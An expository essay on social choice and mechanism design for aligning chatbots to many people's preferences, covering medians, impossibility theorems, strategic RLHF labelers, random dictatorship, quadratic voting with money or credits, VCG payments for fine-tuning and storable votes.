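Taking the median, or middle number, removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the first user asks for 0, the median stays at 40, and asking for more than 40 could only move it further from her ideal. This works as long as preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one ideal value and likes results less the further they are from it on either side.

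The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far each person's ideal is from it. If the third user wanted 500 words, the median would still be 40. It also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the third user loses 3 points of welfare for each word the warning is away from their ideal of 50, while the others lose 1 point for each word away from theirs. The total loss is 40 points at 40 words and only 30 points at 50 words, but the median is still 40. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that this limitation is general. Among rules that treat everyone alike and use only people's ideal values, the strategyproof ones are all medians, sometimes with fixed votes that the designer adds in advance.

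A designer can still give some people more weight, as long as nobody's report affects the weights. From 1954, the companies in the Iranian oil consortium voted each year on Iran's total output, with votes weighted by their fixed shares. The consortium chose the highest level supported by companies with at least 70% of the shares. A company with a large share had more influence, but it couldn't increase that influence by naming an extreme figure. This resembles weighting people by their stakes when an official already knows the stakes.

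### Why scores move to the ends of the scale

People can still exaggerate within a limited scale. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi now each give their best answer 10 points and their worst 0. If everyone scores honestly, Z wins with 21 points, ahead of Y with 20 and X with 10. Ben's favourite is Y, and his honest score for Z is 6. If he gives Z a 0 instead, Z falls to 15 and Y wins. Range normalisation doesn't prevent this, because Ben's scores still run from 0 to 10.

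The same reasoning applies in a large vote. Let $p_X$ be the chance that one more point for Z makes it win instead of X, and $p_Y$ the chance that it makes Z win instead of Y. Ben values Y at 10, Z at 6 and X at 0, so his expected gain from each extra point for Z is

$$6\,p_X - 4\,p_Y.$$

With many voters, Ben's ballot barely changes these chances, so each point he adds to Z's score helps or hurts him by about the same amount. He should therefore give Z a 10 if the expression is positive and a 0 if it is negative. Even when the two terms exactly cancel, his honest score of 6 is no better than either extreme. A voter who has some idea which options are close will thus give every option either the top score or the bottom one.

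This assumes that Ben cares only about who wins. Many people would rather give an honest score, but they then have less influence than people who exaggerate, even if both care equally. Graded labels such as "much better" have the same weakness.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Asking for rankings instead of scores prevents people from exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they can still lie about the order. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C wins the Borda count with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Nine voters rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them pretend to like C least, C drops to 23 and B wins. But if all nine do it, A, their real last choice, wins with 29.

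The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) proved that no reasonable voting rule avoids this problem entirely. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* covers rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule always picks a single winner and never uses chance.
- At least three options can win.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.

Suppose a voting rule uses no randomness, has at least three possible winners, and lets voters rank the options in any order. If the rule is strategyproof, meaning no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite among the options that can win. This result doesn't apply to majority rule between two options, which has only two possible winners. It also doesn't apply to the median, which assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning the options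 lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction.

Asking for intensities as well as rankings doesn't help. Suppose a rule picks one winner when Ana rates her three options 10, 6 and 0, and a different winner when she rates them 10, 1 and 0. Both reports rank the options in the same order, so she prefers the same winner whichever report is true. If her true report would produce the other winner, she gains by lying. A strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance therefore has to ignore how large the gaps in her ranking are.

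In 1977, Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use chance. He assumed that voters submit rankings, that any ranking is possible, and that voters judge a lottery by its expected utility. A strategyproof rule must then be a random mixture of rules that each either depend on one voter's ranking or choose between two options fixed in advance. If there are at least three options and the rule must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, only *random dictatorship* is left. It draws a voter, with probabilities set beforehand, and picks that voter's favourite. If each of the hundred chatbot users is equally likely to be drawn, A has a 60% chance of being chosen, whether the strength of the forty's preference is 3 or 300.

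More rules become possible when people can report how strong their preferences are and the rule can use chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing all the strategyproof rules of this kind is a long-standing open problem.

### How one labeler can ruin the result

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers who care how the trained model behaves and choose their labels to influence it. They model a labeler's reward for an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's measurable features. A strategic labeler chooses labels as if she had different weights.

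Their simplest example has two labelers. Suppose one values only brevity and the other only safety information. Answer P has half a unit of each, and answer Q has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no safety information. P wins by 1 to 0.75 when the developer adds up the true rewards. If the first labeler pretends to dislike safety information as much as she likes brevity, P's total drops to 0.5 and Q wins. Normalisation doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the developer rescales the weights so that each labeler's squared weights add up to 1, Q still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

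A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler. The first labeler pretends to dislike safety information, which makes her look like the person who would be worst off under P.

The damage can be much greater. In a version of their worst case with round numbers, a hundred labelers value only accuracy and one other labeler values only British spelling, all with a weight of 1. P has 9 units of accuracy. Q has no accuracy, 0.1 units of British spelling, and 10 units of emoji, which nobody values. P's true total is 900 and Q's is 0.1. But if the last labeler claims to value emoji with a weight of 100, Q wins with a reported total of about 1,000. His exaggeration destroys almost all the available welfare and gains him 0.1.

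The exaggeration in this example works against a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which fits a separate reward to each labeler and adds the rewards up. It also works only if the limit on weights lets one labeler claim 100 while everyone else uses 1. If everyone's weight had to be 1, Q would get only 10. Ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels, is less vulnerable to exaggeration, because one labeler's influence on a comparison levels off no matter how strong a preference he imitates.

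Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that with $k$ labelers, no strategyproof method, meaning one that gives nobody a reason to lie, can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. For example, one strategyproof method is to always pick the favourite answer of the same labeler. Suppose there are a hundred labelers, and this one values his favourite at 1 and his second choice at 0.99, while the other 99 value his favourite at 0 and his second choice at 1. The method picks his favourite, which is worth 1 in total, although his second choice is worth 99.99.

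The published argument is less secure for methods that use chance. It assumes that the only alternative to choosing between two fixed answers is to give some labeler their favourite. But a method could also pick a labeler at random and toss a coin between that labeler's top two answers, which is strategyproof too. In the paper's example, everyone has a different favourite and the same second choice, so this method would choose the shared answer about half the time and get about half the available welfare. Moving the shared answer far down everyone's list while keeping its value close to 1 would restore the bound, at least for methods that use only rankings. This requires many more possible answers, which a chatbot has.

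### Taking the median of what labelers want

Since complete protection is so expensive, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, the *pessimistic median*. It works in four steps:

1. For each labeler, estimate from their comparisons how much weight they put on each feature.
2. Work out a margin of error, which gives a range of plausible weights for each labeler.
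3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Judge each way the model could behave by its worst result across those possible medians, and choose the behaviour whose worst result is best.

The median limits exaggeration here just as it does for the length of the warning. If most labelers put a negative weight on emoji, nobody can make the median positive by claiming to love them. The protection is only approximate because estimation errors can give a weight the wrong sign, and a labeler might be able to exploit that.

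The limit on what someone can gain by lying holds only under several assumptions. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features. The model must be able to raise or lower every feature independently, which is unrealistic for pairs such as brevity and thoroughness. The comparisons must also cover everything the model might end up doing, because a liar could push the model in any direction. Even then, collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler only halves the limit.

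When the model can adjust each feature independently, it raises a feature as far as possible if the median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. The median is positive when most labelers give the feature a positive weight, so with enough data the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If the sixty give the warning a weight of −1 and the forty give it +3, the median is −1 and the model leaves the warning out.

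Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless claim that the method approaches the welfare optimum as labelers and comparisons increase. Their proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as more labelers join, which happens if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average but not in general. Among the hundred users, the average weight on the warning is +0.6 and the median is −1, and recruiting a million more people in the same proportions would change neither figure. The guarantee therefore fails in populations like this one, where counting intensity would change the decision.

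### Voting on each query separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the developer already knows people's preferences and ask how to combine them. In their framework, a model faces many queries, each with two possible answers, and gives each answer with some probability. A person's welfare from a query is the strength of their preference multiplied by how far the probability of their preferred answer is above one half. If someone prefers B by 3 and the model gives B 80% of the time, their welfare is 3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the model gives each answer half the time, everyone's welfare is 0.

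A supporter of answer B always gains when B becomes more likely, so if stronger reports made B more likely, she would report the greatest strength she could. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore construct rules that record only which answer each person prefers on each query, and they require that voting for an answer never makes it less likely. They prove that all these rules are strategyproof, but they don't prove that no other rules are. In general, a rule is strategyproof if it gives each person their favourite from a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on what other people report. Some menus could make people give up influence on one query to gain it on another, which is also the idea behind quadratic voting.

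Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It picks a person at random for each query and gives the answer that person prefers. A developer wouldn't need to train a separate model for each person, because a single model can usually produce the same average effects by randomizing its answers.

Following a randomly drawn user can be worse than ignoring everyone. If the hundred users always get B, their total welfare is 30. If the model follows a randomly drawn user, they get B only 40% of the time and their total welfare is −6, which is less than a coin toss would give them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the chances of drawing each person, there are preferences for which the rule achieves only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The worst cases occur when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority leans slightly the other way.

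The losses were more moderate in the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed:

| Dataset | Average gap between majority and minority (percentage points) | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (2,387 annotators) | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. But these figures depend on strengths that the researchers inferred from each person's choices, and some of those estimates are poor. The trolley-problem models correctly predicted only 60% of the choices that weren't used to fit them, compared with 88% for kidney allocation and about 75% for chatbot answers. The 41.8% in particular is a rough guess.

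### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof?

Kleine Buening and colleagues say that existing RLHF methods are open to manipulation, while Wojtowicz and colleagues find a case in which pooled RLHF is strategyproof. This apparent disagreement comes from how noisy people's choices are.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model trained on pooled labels has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random labeler for each query and copying that labeler's choice. This holds if the training queries resemble those in real use and the model follows the probabilities its rewards imply. Training can break the second condition by pushing the model further towards the majority.

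If labelers always choose the answer they prefer, a labeler's choice shows only which answer she prefers, not how strongly. Choosing the other answer would make her preferred one less likely, so she has no reason to lie. Pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this limiting case.

When choices are noisy, a labeler can also vary how *often* she picks each side. If she has a strength of 1 and is honest, she picks A about 73% of the time. If she imitates someone with a strength of 3, she picks it 95% of the time, which moves the model towards A. Imitating someone with a greater strength would always work better, so she has no best report.

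For the hundred users, honest and noisy labels give A a 46% share. If the sixty start choosing A every time, its share rises to 62%, and if the forty respond by always choosing B, it falls to 60%. By then the labels contain no noise, nobody can gain by changing theirs, and total welfare has fallen from about 2.5 to −6. The two papers can therefore describe the beginning and end of the same process. RLHF can be manipulated while noise carries information about intensity, and it becomes strategyproof once exaggeration has removed that information.

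The word "exaggerate" may be unfair to some of these labelers, because reading carefully makes labels more consistent, just as pretending to care more does. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as answering from false weights, so labelers who correct their own random mistakes aren't lying.

### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum

A developer who is more worried about harm than about lying could set a *welfare floor*, a minimum below which no person's welfare may fall, and maximise total welfare subject to that limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is the same as maximising a weighted sum in which people who would otherwise fall below the floor get extra weight. On the chatbot data, maximising total welfare, RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Floors limited these losses, but tighter floors reduced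 average welfare. Most of that reduction came from accommodating a small number of annotators.

Floors can make exaggeration more rewarding, though. Suppose that nobody's welfare may fall below −0.5. The hundred users can then get B every time, because a supporter of A with a strength of 1 loses exactly 0.5. But if just one of the sixty claims a strength of 10, the floor allows B no more than 55% of the time:

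$$10 \times (0.5 - 0.55) = -0.5.$$

One possible floor in the paper avoids this by limiting each person's loss to a share of the most they could gain. Claiming to care ten times as much then multiplies both amounts by ten, which changes nothing. The drawback is that a person who hardly cares gets as much protection as someone who cares a great deal. With a limit of 5%, the hundred users would get B at most 52.5% of the time, however strongly the forty felt.

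### Limiting the gain from lying

A rule can also accept that people will sometimes gain by lying and put a ceiling on what they can achieve. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who like it best. They call this *population-proportional alignment*. Comparisons of two answers don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. If an answer wins only 35% of its comparisons with some rival, no more than 35% of people can have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues take each answer's worst result against any rival, $u_i$, and set its probability to

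$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

In the example with 23 voters, A's worst result is 8 votes out of 23, B's is 11 and C's is 10. The method therefore gives A a probability of 8/29, or about 28%, B about 38% and C about 34%. The true shares of first choices are 35%, 39% and 26%.

A's eight supporters can still gain by lying. Half of them prefer B to C, and the other half prefer C. If they all claim to prefer B, C's worst result falls from 10 votes to 6, and A's probability rises from 28% to 32%. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share $w$ of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above $(w+1)/2$ by misreporting. For A's supporters this limit is 67%, but a tighter formula in the paper gives 35%. The guarantee applies to everyone who shares a favourite acting together, but it doesn't make the rule strategyproof for individuals.

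Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When a group misreported its preferences under RLHF, the probability of its favourite film being picked rose by 6.1 percentage points on average. The rise was 1.2 points for Nash learning and about 0.09 points for their method at one intermediate setting. This protection makes the method's picks less popular. At its most proportional setting, the method's pick beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

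Like random dictatorship, the method counts first choices and ignores how strongly people hold them. With only two answers, it picks each one in exact proportion to the share of people who prefer it, so the hundred users would get A 60% of the time.

### Do real labelers exaggerate?

All three papers explore what a strategic person could gain, but none tests whether real labelers exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved results about labelers who lie in whatever way benefits them most. Kim and colleagues used real film rankings but simulated the lies. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed people's recorded choices without checking them for exaggeration.

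People don't always exaggerate when they can. In the survey experiment by Cavaillé and her co-authors, ordinary rating scales were reasonably good at identifying people who later acted on their opinions. That wouldn't have been possible if everyone had chosen the strongest answer. But those respondents couldn't change a policy by overstating their views, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who know their ratings will shape a chatbot.

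The incentive to exaggerate probably varies widely. A paid labeler who rates answers on hundreds of unrelated subjects has a tiny influence on each and may not care about most of them. An activist who joins a public exercise on how chatbots should discuss abortion has much more reason to exaggerate, and giving every answer the strongest rating takes no extra effort. A developer who tested only paid labelers could easily conclude that exaggeration is rare, then find a lot of it after inviting the public to take part.

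## How does quadratic voting put a price on strength of feeling?

People exaggerate because they lose nothing by reporting a stronger preference. Under *quadratic voting*, they have to buy their votes, and $v$ votes on an issue cost $v^2$ dollars. One vote costs \$1, two cost \$4 and ten cost \$100. The side with more votes wins, and the organisers share the money equally among all the voters.

Suppose that winning is worth $u$ dollars to a voter, and that each vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by $p$. Her expected gain from buying $v$ votes is

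$$puv - v^2.$$

A little more voting power brings her $pu$ per vote and costs her $2v$ per vote. She therefore stops buying when the two are equal, at

$$v = \frac{pu}{2}.$$

If everyone has the same $p$, each person's votes are proportional to their intensity, so adding up the votes amounts to adding up the intensities.

The same holds when people buy whole votes. The second vote costs an extra \$3, the third \$5, the fourth \$7 and the fifth \$9. In *Quadratic Voting* (The Big Questions), the economist Steven Landsburg points out that someone who values each vote at \$8 will buy four, and someone who values each at \$24 will buy twelve.

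Suppose the hundred chatbot users now have to pay for their votes. Getting A is worth \$100 to each of its sixty supporters, getting B is worth \$300 to each of its forty, and everyone thinks a vote has a 1% chance of changing the result. Each supporter of A buys half a vote and each supporter of B buys one and a half, so B wins by 60 to 30. When people could state their own strengths, one supporter of A could reverse the result by claiming a strength of 62 instead of 1. With quadratic voting, she would need more than 30.5 votes, which would cost her over \$930, to get a result worth \$100 to her.

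The sixty pay 25 cents each and the forty pay \$2.25 each. The total is \$105, so everyone gets \$1.05 back. Posner and Weyl say such refunds fully compensate people on the losing side who have weak preferences, but this is true only of what they spent on votes. Each of the sixty gains 80 cents in cash but loses an outcome worth \$100.

### Why the square?

If votes had a fixed price of \$2, each would still be worth \$1 to a supporter of A and \$3 to a supporter of B. The sixty would buy nothing, and the forty would keep buying until their extra votes had too little effect to be worth \$2. B would win, but a single supporter of B could beat ninety-nine supporters of A in the same way, even though he would gain \$300 and they would lose \$9,900 between them. Posner and Weyl report that, under a variety of assumptions, a fixed price makes the person with the most intense preference a dictator.

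A price that rises faster than the square has the opposite fault. If $v$ votes cost $v^k$, with $k$ greater than 1, the best number to buy is

$$v = \left(\frac{pu}{k}\right)^{1/(k-1)},$$

so a person who cares three times as much buys $3^{1/(k-1)}$ times as many votes. The table scales the totals so that A always gets 60.

| Price of $v$ votes | Votes per supporter of B, for each vote per supporter of A | Total for B | Winner |
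|---|---|---|---|
| $v^{1.5}$ | 9 | 360 | B |
| $v^2$ | 3 | 120 | B |
| $v^3$ | 1.73 | 69 | B |
| $v^4$ | 1.44 | 58 | A |
| $v^{11}$ | 1.12 | 45 | A |

As $k$ grows, everyone buys about one vote, which is ordinary majority rule. With $k = 1.5$, eleven supporters of B could outvote eighty-nine supporters of A, although the eighty-nine have far more at stake in total. Only $k = 2$ gives the correct ratio of 3. Lalley and Weyl (2018) explain in *Quadratic Voting* that votes are proportional to value only if the cost of one more vote rises linearly, which requires a quadratic price.

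Before the term "quadratic voting" existed, the economists Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed quadratic prices for deciding how much of a public good to provide, and Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser gave an early version of the argument above. Weyl later applied the idea to choices between two options.

### What happens in a large electorate

The derivation takes $p$ as given, but $p$ depends on what everyone else buys. If the hundred users could foresee a result of 60 to 30, one more vote couldn't matter, and nobody would buy any. Showing that the rule works requires finding a pattern of buying that each voter would still choose when all the others follow it.

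Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, do this under several assumptions:

- Each person's value for winning comes from the same bounded distribution, independently of everyone else's. People know the distribution and their own value, but not the values of others.
- A dollar is worth the same to everyone.
- When the vote is nearly tied, the result lies somewhere between the two options instead of switching abruptly. This is mainly a mathematical convenience.

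They prove that the expected welfare loss, compared with always choosing the better option, shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. They also show that the simple derivation rests on a false assumption, that everyone has the same $p$.

When the population is evenly balanced, so that the average value is zero, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values. The number of votes each person buys shrinks slowly as the electorate grows. With sixteen times as many voters, each person buys about half as many votes.

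In the other case, B is better on average. If B were certain to win, its supporters would have no reason to pay for votes. But if they bought very few, many supporters of A could each cheaply outbid all of them. B's supporters therefore end up buying just enough votes to deter everyone except the most extreme opponent the distribution allows. If the electorate includes such a person, she buys enough votes to reverse the result alone. Lalley and Weyl call these people *extremists*. They appear when the range of in-between results is narrow, and the chance that an electorate contains one is inversely proportional to its size. B's supporters buy votes partly because of that small chance, since it is almost the only situation in which their votes could matter.

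So the theorem allows for a single voter overturning the right decision, but this is very unlikely in a large group. The problem is more serious in a small group. Posner and Weyl imagine several moderate voters facing one person with a very strong preference. The moderates assume everyone else is moderate too, and only she knows otherwise. If they care more in total than she does, they may expect an easy win and buy too few votes, letting her win when she shouldn't. If she cares more than all of them together, she may be the one who is overconfident and buys too few. According to Posner and Weyl, simulations suggest that a few dozen voters are almost always enough for an efficient result.

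The assumption of independence is harder to accept for a chatbot. A newspaper story about a teenager harmed by diet advice could make thousands of users feel strongly about the warning on the same day. A user upset by the story would have reason to think that many others were too, and that B would win without her vote. Her $p$ would be lower than that of a user who missed the story, so the people who cared most would buy too few votes to reflect how strongly they felt.

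### Do the rich get more say?

The assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone is false. In the earlier example, a user with \$500,000 would pay 25 times as much as a user with \$20,000 for the same improvement in well-being. Under quadratic voting, she would buy 25 times as many votes and pay 625 times as much for them, which by assumption she can afford.

Posner and Weyl reply that rich people are often on both sides of an issue, so their votes partly cancel out. They add that because the price rises with the square of the number of votes, one person would have to spend more than \$1 million to outvote a thousand people who spend \$1 each. They also argue that the rich can't use the system simply to take money from the poor. Suppose a law would take \$1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give \$50 to everyone in the richest 1%. A rich person would pay at most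 \$49 to get it passed, which buys seven votes. But there are fifty losers for each winner, and if each loser spends 25 cents on half a vote, the fifty have twenty-five votes between them.

This last reply works because a transfer is measured in dollars, and a rich person doesn't value \$50 more than a poor person does. It doesn't help with things other than money. Posner and Weyl accept that the rich will pay more for these, but answer that the payments go back to everyone, so people who care little about public questions get cash to spend on food or clothing. Landsburg answers that anyone who objects to inequality should argue for redistributing income and leave the voting rule alone.

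Neither answer is much use to a chatbot developer, who can't redistribute income. Suppose the developer has to choose between improving the model's help with benefit claims and improving its help with tax planning. Wealthier voters would probably favor tax planning, and a refund of a dollar or so wouldn't compensate the other voters for losing help with a claim.

### Voice credits

The usual solution is to replace dollars with *voice credits*. Everyone gets the same number, say 100, to spend across several issues, and $v$ votes on an issue still cost $v^2$ credits. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed a version of this in 2017. Wealth no longer matters, but the votes now measure how much a voter cares about an issue relative to the others, instead of how much money they would pay to influence it.

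Suppose a voter has strengths $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ on the different issues and thinks her votes are equally likely to matter on each. She does best when the last credit she spends on every issue brings the same expected gain. If $\lambda$ stands for that gain, her votes on issue $k$ are

$$v_k = \frac{p u_k}{2\lambda}.$$

This is the formula for money divided by $\lambda$, which is what one more credit is worth to her. Under Lalley and Weyl's assumptions, one more dollar is worth the same to everyone, so $\lambda$ is the same for everyone too. But a credit is worth more to someone who cares a great deal about many issues, because she has more good uses for it. Since her votes have to cost exactly 100 credits in total,

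$$v_k = 10 \times \frac{u_k}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \cdots}}.$$

The square root of the sum of a voter's squared strengths is the geometric length of her list of strengths. Giving every voter the same number of credits therefore rescales all their lists to the same length, which is a kind of normalisation close to variance normalisation. With 100 credits, a voter with strengths of 3 and 4 casts 6 votes on one issue and 8 on the other, as does a voter with strengths of 30 and 40, or 0.3 and 0.4.

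If the hundred users have only the warning to vote on and can't save credits for later, they all put their 100 credits on it. Each casts ten votes, and A wins by 600 to 400, just as under majority rule. A second issue changes this. Let the users also vote on whether the chatbot should make jokes:

| | Strength: warning | Strength: jokes | Votes: warning | Votes: jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the sixty | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
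| Each of the forty, if they care little about jokes | 3 | 1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Each of the forty, if they care a lot about jokes | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

In the first case, the forty win the vote on the warning by 379 to 268. In the second, they lose it by 268 to 179, although they care about the warning as much as before and the sixty haven't changed. Quadratic voting with credits can show that a person cares more about warnings than about jokes, but not that she cares more about warnings than somebody else does. As with other kinds of normalisation, this is a loss only if some people care more than others overall.

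Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, note that nobody had rigorously studied quadratic voting with a fixed budget, and offer a formal model of it. They argue that results for votes bought with money should also hold for votes bought with credits when the electorate is large enough, since each person would then spend very little money. This seems wrong because unspent credits are worthless in their model, so voters have no reason to hold any back, however many people are voting. Someone who barely cares about anything casts as many votes as someone who cares intensely, and the proof that votes add up to total welfare no longer applies.

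### When some votes are closer than others

Credits also give people a reason to misstate which issues they care about. If a vote on issue $k$ has a chance $p_k$ of changing the result, the best number of votes is proportional to $p_k u_k$, not $u_k$ alone. If a vote is four times as likely to decide the warning issue as the jokes issue, the voter with strengths of 3 on the warning and 4 on jokes should cast about 9.5 votes on the warning and 3.2 on jokes. Someone reading her ballot would conclude that she cares three times as much about the warning, although she cares more about jokes.

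This matters much less with money. Everyone would buy more votes on the close issue, but if people agreed about how close it was, they would all increase their votes by the same factor, and the totals would still reflect how strongly they felt. With credits, extra votes on one issue have to come out of the budget for the others, and people differ in how much they want to spend on those. In the extreme case, where everyone knows that the warning is the only close issue, they all spend their whole budget on it and the result is majority rule again. Published polls could therefore make credits work worse by showing which results are already settled.

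The same thing happens in a single vote with several options. Ben scored Y at 10, Z at 6 and X at 0. If Y has no chance and the contest is between Z and X, Ben does best to spend half his credits on about 7 votes for Z and the other half on about 7 votes against X, leaving none for Y, his favourite. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting with several options can reward people for putting another option ahead of their favourite, whether they buy votes with money or credits. They also prove that adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the winner if people leave their other votes unchanged. But with a fixed budget, a voter who has spent everything can support the copy only by taking credits from other votes. The assumption that other votes stay unchanged matters for chatbots, because they can easily produce near-copies.

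None of this shows that people will vote this carefully. Many will probably spread their credits according to what they care about and never think about $p_k$, though the theory doesn't guarantee that either.

### Paying for the harm to everyone else

Under an older method, the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, each voter does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other voters do. People state how much each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and each person pays for the loss that their report causes to everyone else.

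Suppose three clinics share a chatbot that can give answer A or answer B. B is worth \$5,000 more than A to the children's clinic. A is worth \$3,000 more than B to the eye clinic and \$1,000 more to the dental clinic. B wins by \$5,000 to \$4,000. Without the children's clinic, the others would have had A, so the children's clinic pays the \$4,000 they lose and comes out \$1,000 ahead. It would pay the same if it claimed \$50,000. If the eye clinic falsely claims \$4,500, A wins, but the eye clinic has to pay \$4,000, which is the \$5,000 the children's clinic loses minus the \$1,000 the dental clinic gains. Since A is worth only \$3,000 to the eye clinic, it ends up \$1,000 worse off than if it had told the truth.

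One advantage over quadratic voting is that nobody has to guess how close the vote is. None of the hundred users would pay anything, because B leads by 120 to 60 and no single person changes the result. But the rich can still pay more for the same benefit, and two people who exaggerate together can each avoid paying. Posner and Weyl also think the mechanism is too complex for ordinary politics.

Quadratic voting may suit organisations that share the cost of training a model. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups such as hospitals in one city or departments of one company. Each group reports how many members it has and how much they value each possible answer. The provider trains a single model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for differing from the original model.

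Without payments, a group can do better by making its preferences look more extreme. If it values at least two answers differently and its lowest value is above zero, it can gain by lowering that value, whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues rescale the values so that every group has the same maximum or the same sum, but this doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

Their solution is to charge group $i$

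$$\text{payment}_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i),$$

where $W_{-i}$ is the total reward of all the other groups, minus the drift penalty. This is the VCG charge with the penalty added. Under it, no group can gain by lying about its values or its size, and an honest group never ends up worse off than if it got nothing and paid nothing. If errors of up to $\varepsilon$ creep into the values that the provider uses, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its values.

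The first term of the formula takes the most computation, because the provider has to train an extra model for every group to find out how well the other groups would have done without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One uses versions of the model saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees that honest reporting is a group's best strategy. The other stops each extra training run early, which keeps the guarantee but means the provider may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

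The researchers tested the payments on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one experiment, one group cared about harmlessness and another about humour. In a second, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. A group that exaggerated its size, or how far its values differed from the other group's, got a model it liked better. But its payment rose by more than it gained, so reporting honestly was the best choice in every case. This shows that the formula works on real models, but it provides little evidence about how people would behave, since the researchers generated the reports themselves and chose among blends of models they had already trained.

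The setup also gives groups little way to express intensity. Every member's values are scaled to the same maximum or sum, so if the forty care three times as much as the sixty, they can show it only by claiming to be 120 people. The payments wouldn't discourage this claim, because a group's size acts as its weight and a weight of 120 matches what the forty would pay. And as with any payment in money, a rich group could justify a larger claim than a poor one with the same needs.

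### Bonus votes

The economist Alessandra Casella's *storable votes* work without money or a quadratic formula. A committee that meets monthly might give each member twelve votes at the start of the year, to spread over the meetings as they like. More often, each member gets one regular vote on every decision plus a small stock of bonus votes. The referendum scheme described earlier, with its single bonus vote, is a similar system.

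Suppose a committee of seven splits four to three. If all three members of the minority use a bonus vote, they have six votes. They win if no more than one of the other four does the same, since the majority then has at most five. So the minority wins when it cares more about this decision than about the other decisions it votes on, and most of the majority doesn't. The forty chatbot users could win the same way. With their bonus votes they have 80 votes, and they win if fewer than twenty of the other sixty use theirs.

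A member who casts a second vote on one decision has one fewer to cast elsewhere. This one-for-one trade is fixed, so in a large electorate it has the same fault as selling votes at \$2 each. A voter with ten bonus votes and two equally close issues should put all ten on the issue they feel more strongly about, whether their strengths are 3 and 2.9 or 3 and 0.1. The bonus votes therefore show which issue someone cares about most, but not by how much. In a small committee, people have more reason to spread their votes, because each extra vote on the same decision is less likely to matter than the one before.

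Storable votes are much easier to explain than quadratic voting. For a group that decides only a few questions at a time, that may matter more than the extra information in a quadratic ballot.

### A quota of strong claims

Storable votes led Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) to a more general idea. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, they let people report exactly how strongly they feel, but limit how often they can report each level of strength.

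In their example, two people decide between two options. Each person prefers one option with a strength of 1 or 2, and all four combinations of direction and strength are equally likely. The aim is to pick the option with the higher total strength and toss a coin if they tie. This can't work with a single decision, because everyone would claim a strength of 2.

Now suppose they face eight such decisions together. Each person must claim a strong preference for the first option on two of them, a mild preference for it on two, and likewise for the second option. If the other person's claims are equally likely to be any of the four, a strong claim wins 87.5% of the time and a mild claim wins 62.5% of the time. Someone who cares strongly about one decision and mildly about another can expect

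$$0.875 \times 2 + 0.625 \times 1 = 2.375$$

by telling the truth, and only 2.125 by swapping the two claims. Strong claims are scarce, so she does best to use them where she really cares.

She may still have to misstate some of her preferences. If she feels strongly about six of the eight decisions, she has to call two of them mild. But with many decisions, the proportion she feels strongly about gets close to the expected one. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as more independent decisions are linked, the most a person can gain by being less truthful than the quota allows shrinks towards zero, and the results approach the ones the designer was aiming for. The share of forced misstatements is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions cuts it to about a tenth. Groups who plan their claims together can't gain much either.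 Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in their *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later corrected a bound used in the argument and confirmed the theorem.

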